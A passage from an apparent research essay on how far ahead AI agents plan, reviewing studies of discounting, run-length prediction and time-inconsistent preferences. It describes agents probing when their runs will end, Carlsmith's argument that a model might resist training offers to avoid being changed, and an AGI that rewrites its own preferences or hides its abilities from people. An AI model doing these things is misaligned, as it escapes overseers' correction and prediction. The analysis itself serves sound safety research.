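Another weakness of both a fixed end and a high stopping chance is that they shorten the horizon only for rewards the agent must be running to collect. They therefore do little to limit how far ahead an agent plans if, like the parent thinking of an inheritance, it cares about what happens after its episode ends.

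### From the calculation to a real agent

This calculation predicts an agent's behaviour only if the agent values rewards after the present step, holds beliefs roughly like those in the calculation, and can take actions that increase later rewards. A program that labels one photograph per episode has no such actions, however long it expects to run.

Current AI agents can only roughly predict how long they will run. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to predict how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed the agents in separate runs. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too long.

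The agents were much better at estimating how long a finished task had taken, but mainly because their work records contained timestamps and similar clues. When the researchers removed these, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38. An agent that relies on such clues may have no settled belief about how long it has survived unless something prompts it to check them.

Some agents may try to find out on their own when they will stop. In an investigation cited by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Von Arx and colleagues report that agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs used an outside "heartbeat" signal to probe when their runs would end. This is evidence that the agents were interested in when their runs would end, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a longer run.

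Agents also misjudge whether they can finish in time. Lin, Wang and colleagues tested five leading models in *BAGEN* (2026) and found that they overestimated their chances of staying within a budget and were slow to recognise that they would fail. An agent with this bias might work towards benefits that would arrive only after it had stopped.

An agent can also hold the right belief and fail to act on it. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a stated deadline. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. A small model, Qwen3-4B, still chose the larger sum about half the time, depending on the order of the options. Leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly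 in at least 95% of cases.

So the better models can use a deadline that someone gives them. The experiment doesn't show that they would form a sensible belief about an unknown stopping time, or revise it as they keep running. In a separate questionnaire, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that models discounted money several times less steeply than people do, but that a model's time preference varied with the context. A discount rate measured in one task is therefore not a reliable guide to what a model will do in another.

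### Whether an agent learns the discount used in training

The discount factor used in training is a reasonable starting point for estimating an agent's horizon if the agent chooses actions by comparing learned Q-values, because those values include the discount. For example, γ = 0.99 suggests a horizon of about a hundred steps. The discount factor is a less reliable guide for an agent that learns a policy directly, because γ affects which actions training reinforces, but the resulting policy need not contain a discount.

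Developers often choose γ to make learning more stable rather than to express what they want. In the experiments of *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020), the best discount factor for the value estimates was always below 1, although the goal was the undiscounted total. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) also reports that agents trained with a discount did better than those trained without one, in tasks of up to 2,000 steps, even though γ = 0.99 gives almost no weight to a reward 1,000 steps away. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that choosing γ this way makes it unclear whether γ is a property of the task or a setting of the learning method.

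In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that goals do not come with time limits by default, so a model could come to care about a longer period than its training covers. A model that has five minutes to solve a mathematical problem may learn to want the problem solved, and that goal doesn't expire after five minutes. Evolution has had only a few billion years to shape people, yet some of them try to influence what happens a trillion years from now. A model may also measure time in tokens or simulated steps, in which case a limit it learned in training would not correspond to any fixed period outside training.

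Training does push against such goals when they reduce reward. Carlsmith imagines the same model spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. The letter would earn no reward, so training would make this behaviour less likely. Developers could also offer a model the chance to give up reward now for more after the training period, and penalise it for accepting. Carlsmith warns that this works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands, a model with a long-term goal might refuse the offer just to avoid being changed.

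So training penalises a long-term goal only if the goal lowers reward during training, and a goal that doesn't change the model's actions in training can persist. Carlsmith suspects that longer training periods make lasting goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice at thinking about distant consequences, but he calls part of this intuition hazy.

Even with γ = 0, a learning method can favour actions that increase later rewards. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gave 0.5 more reward than cooperating at the present step, but it reduced the next reward by 1. An agent that maximises only its present reward should defect.

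Agents trained with REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts the policy directly, almost always defected. But when the researchers trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, large populations often learned to cooperate, because cooperative agents received more reward over time and so were copied more. Rotating the agents between environments largely prevented this, because each agent's cooperation then benefited the next agent placed in that environment.

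Q-learning with γ = 0 also settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 0 per step, while one that keeps defecting earns −0.5. After several defections in a row, the agent therefore underestimates the value of defecting and goes back to cooperating, because it attributes the effect of its previous action to its present one.

These agents show that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Their behaviour doesn't prove a long-term preference, since none of them needed to value the future. Farquhar and colleagues similarly caution that their own method removes a training incentive for long schemes but doesn't guarantee that the agent has no such schemes. They compare this to language models, which learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

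A direct test would be more informative than the training settings. Researchers could offer a trained agent choices that give up some reward now for more later, at various delays, including some longer than any in training, and see which it accepts. If its choices followed γ^t at delays well beyond those in training, that would be good evidence that it had learned the discount as a preference.

### An agent that disagrees with its later self

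If an agent does learn to discount, the discount may not be geometric. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers an artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad abilities at or above human level, that weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t). On Monday, it compares a reward of 16 on Tuesday with a reward of 30 on Wednesday. It values these at 8 and 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday, it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

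Miller and Yampolskiy argue that if an AI's preferences emerge unpredictably from its code, they will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most discount functions are. That conclusion doesn't follow, because training does not pick discount functions at random. An agent might also have no discount function, only a goal such as finishing a task. Their argument is more convincing for an AI that copies human preferences, which are often time-inconsistent.

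An agent that foresaw its change of mind could rewrite its preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest replacing the weight 1/(1+t) with 1/(1+t+m), where m is the time since the rewrite. If the agent does this on Monday, the rewards are still worth 8 and 10 on Tuesday, so it waits. An agent with Sozou's prior and a mean hazard rate of 1 per day would reach the same ranking by updating on its survival, without changing its preferences.

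The rewrite also lengthens the agent's horizon. At first, one day of delay halves a reward's weight, but after 99 days an extra day reduces it by only 1%. A designer who chose a steep hyperbola to keep an agent short-sighted could therefore end up with a patient one, because the agent rewrote itself to carry out its original plans.

Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an agent might not make this change. Its creators may have prevented it from altering its preferences, or it may dislike altering them. It might delay the change to hide its abilities from people or to do something more urgent first. It might also control its later self differently, for instance by limiting that self's intelligence or information so that following the old plan becomes the safest choice. If it expected to travel close to the speed of light, it would also have to decide which clock should measure m.

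Some of these possibilities are remote, but all of them would make the agent harder to predict, because an observer would need to know both what it wants now and how it will deal with wanting something else later. Miller and Yampolskiy therefore advise programmers who can choose an AI's preferences to make them time-consistent.
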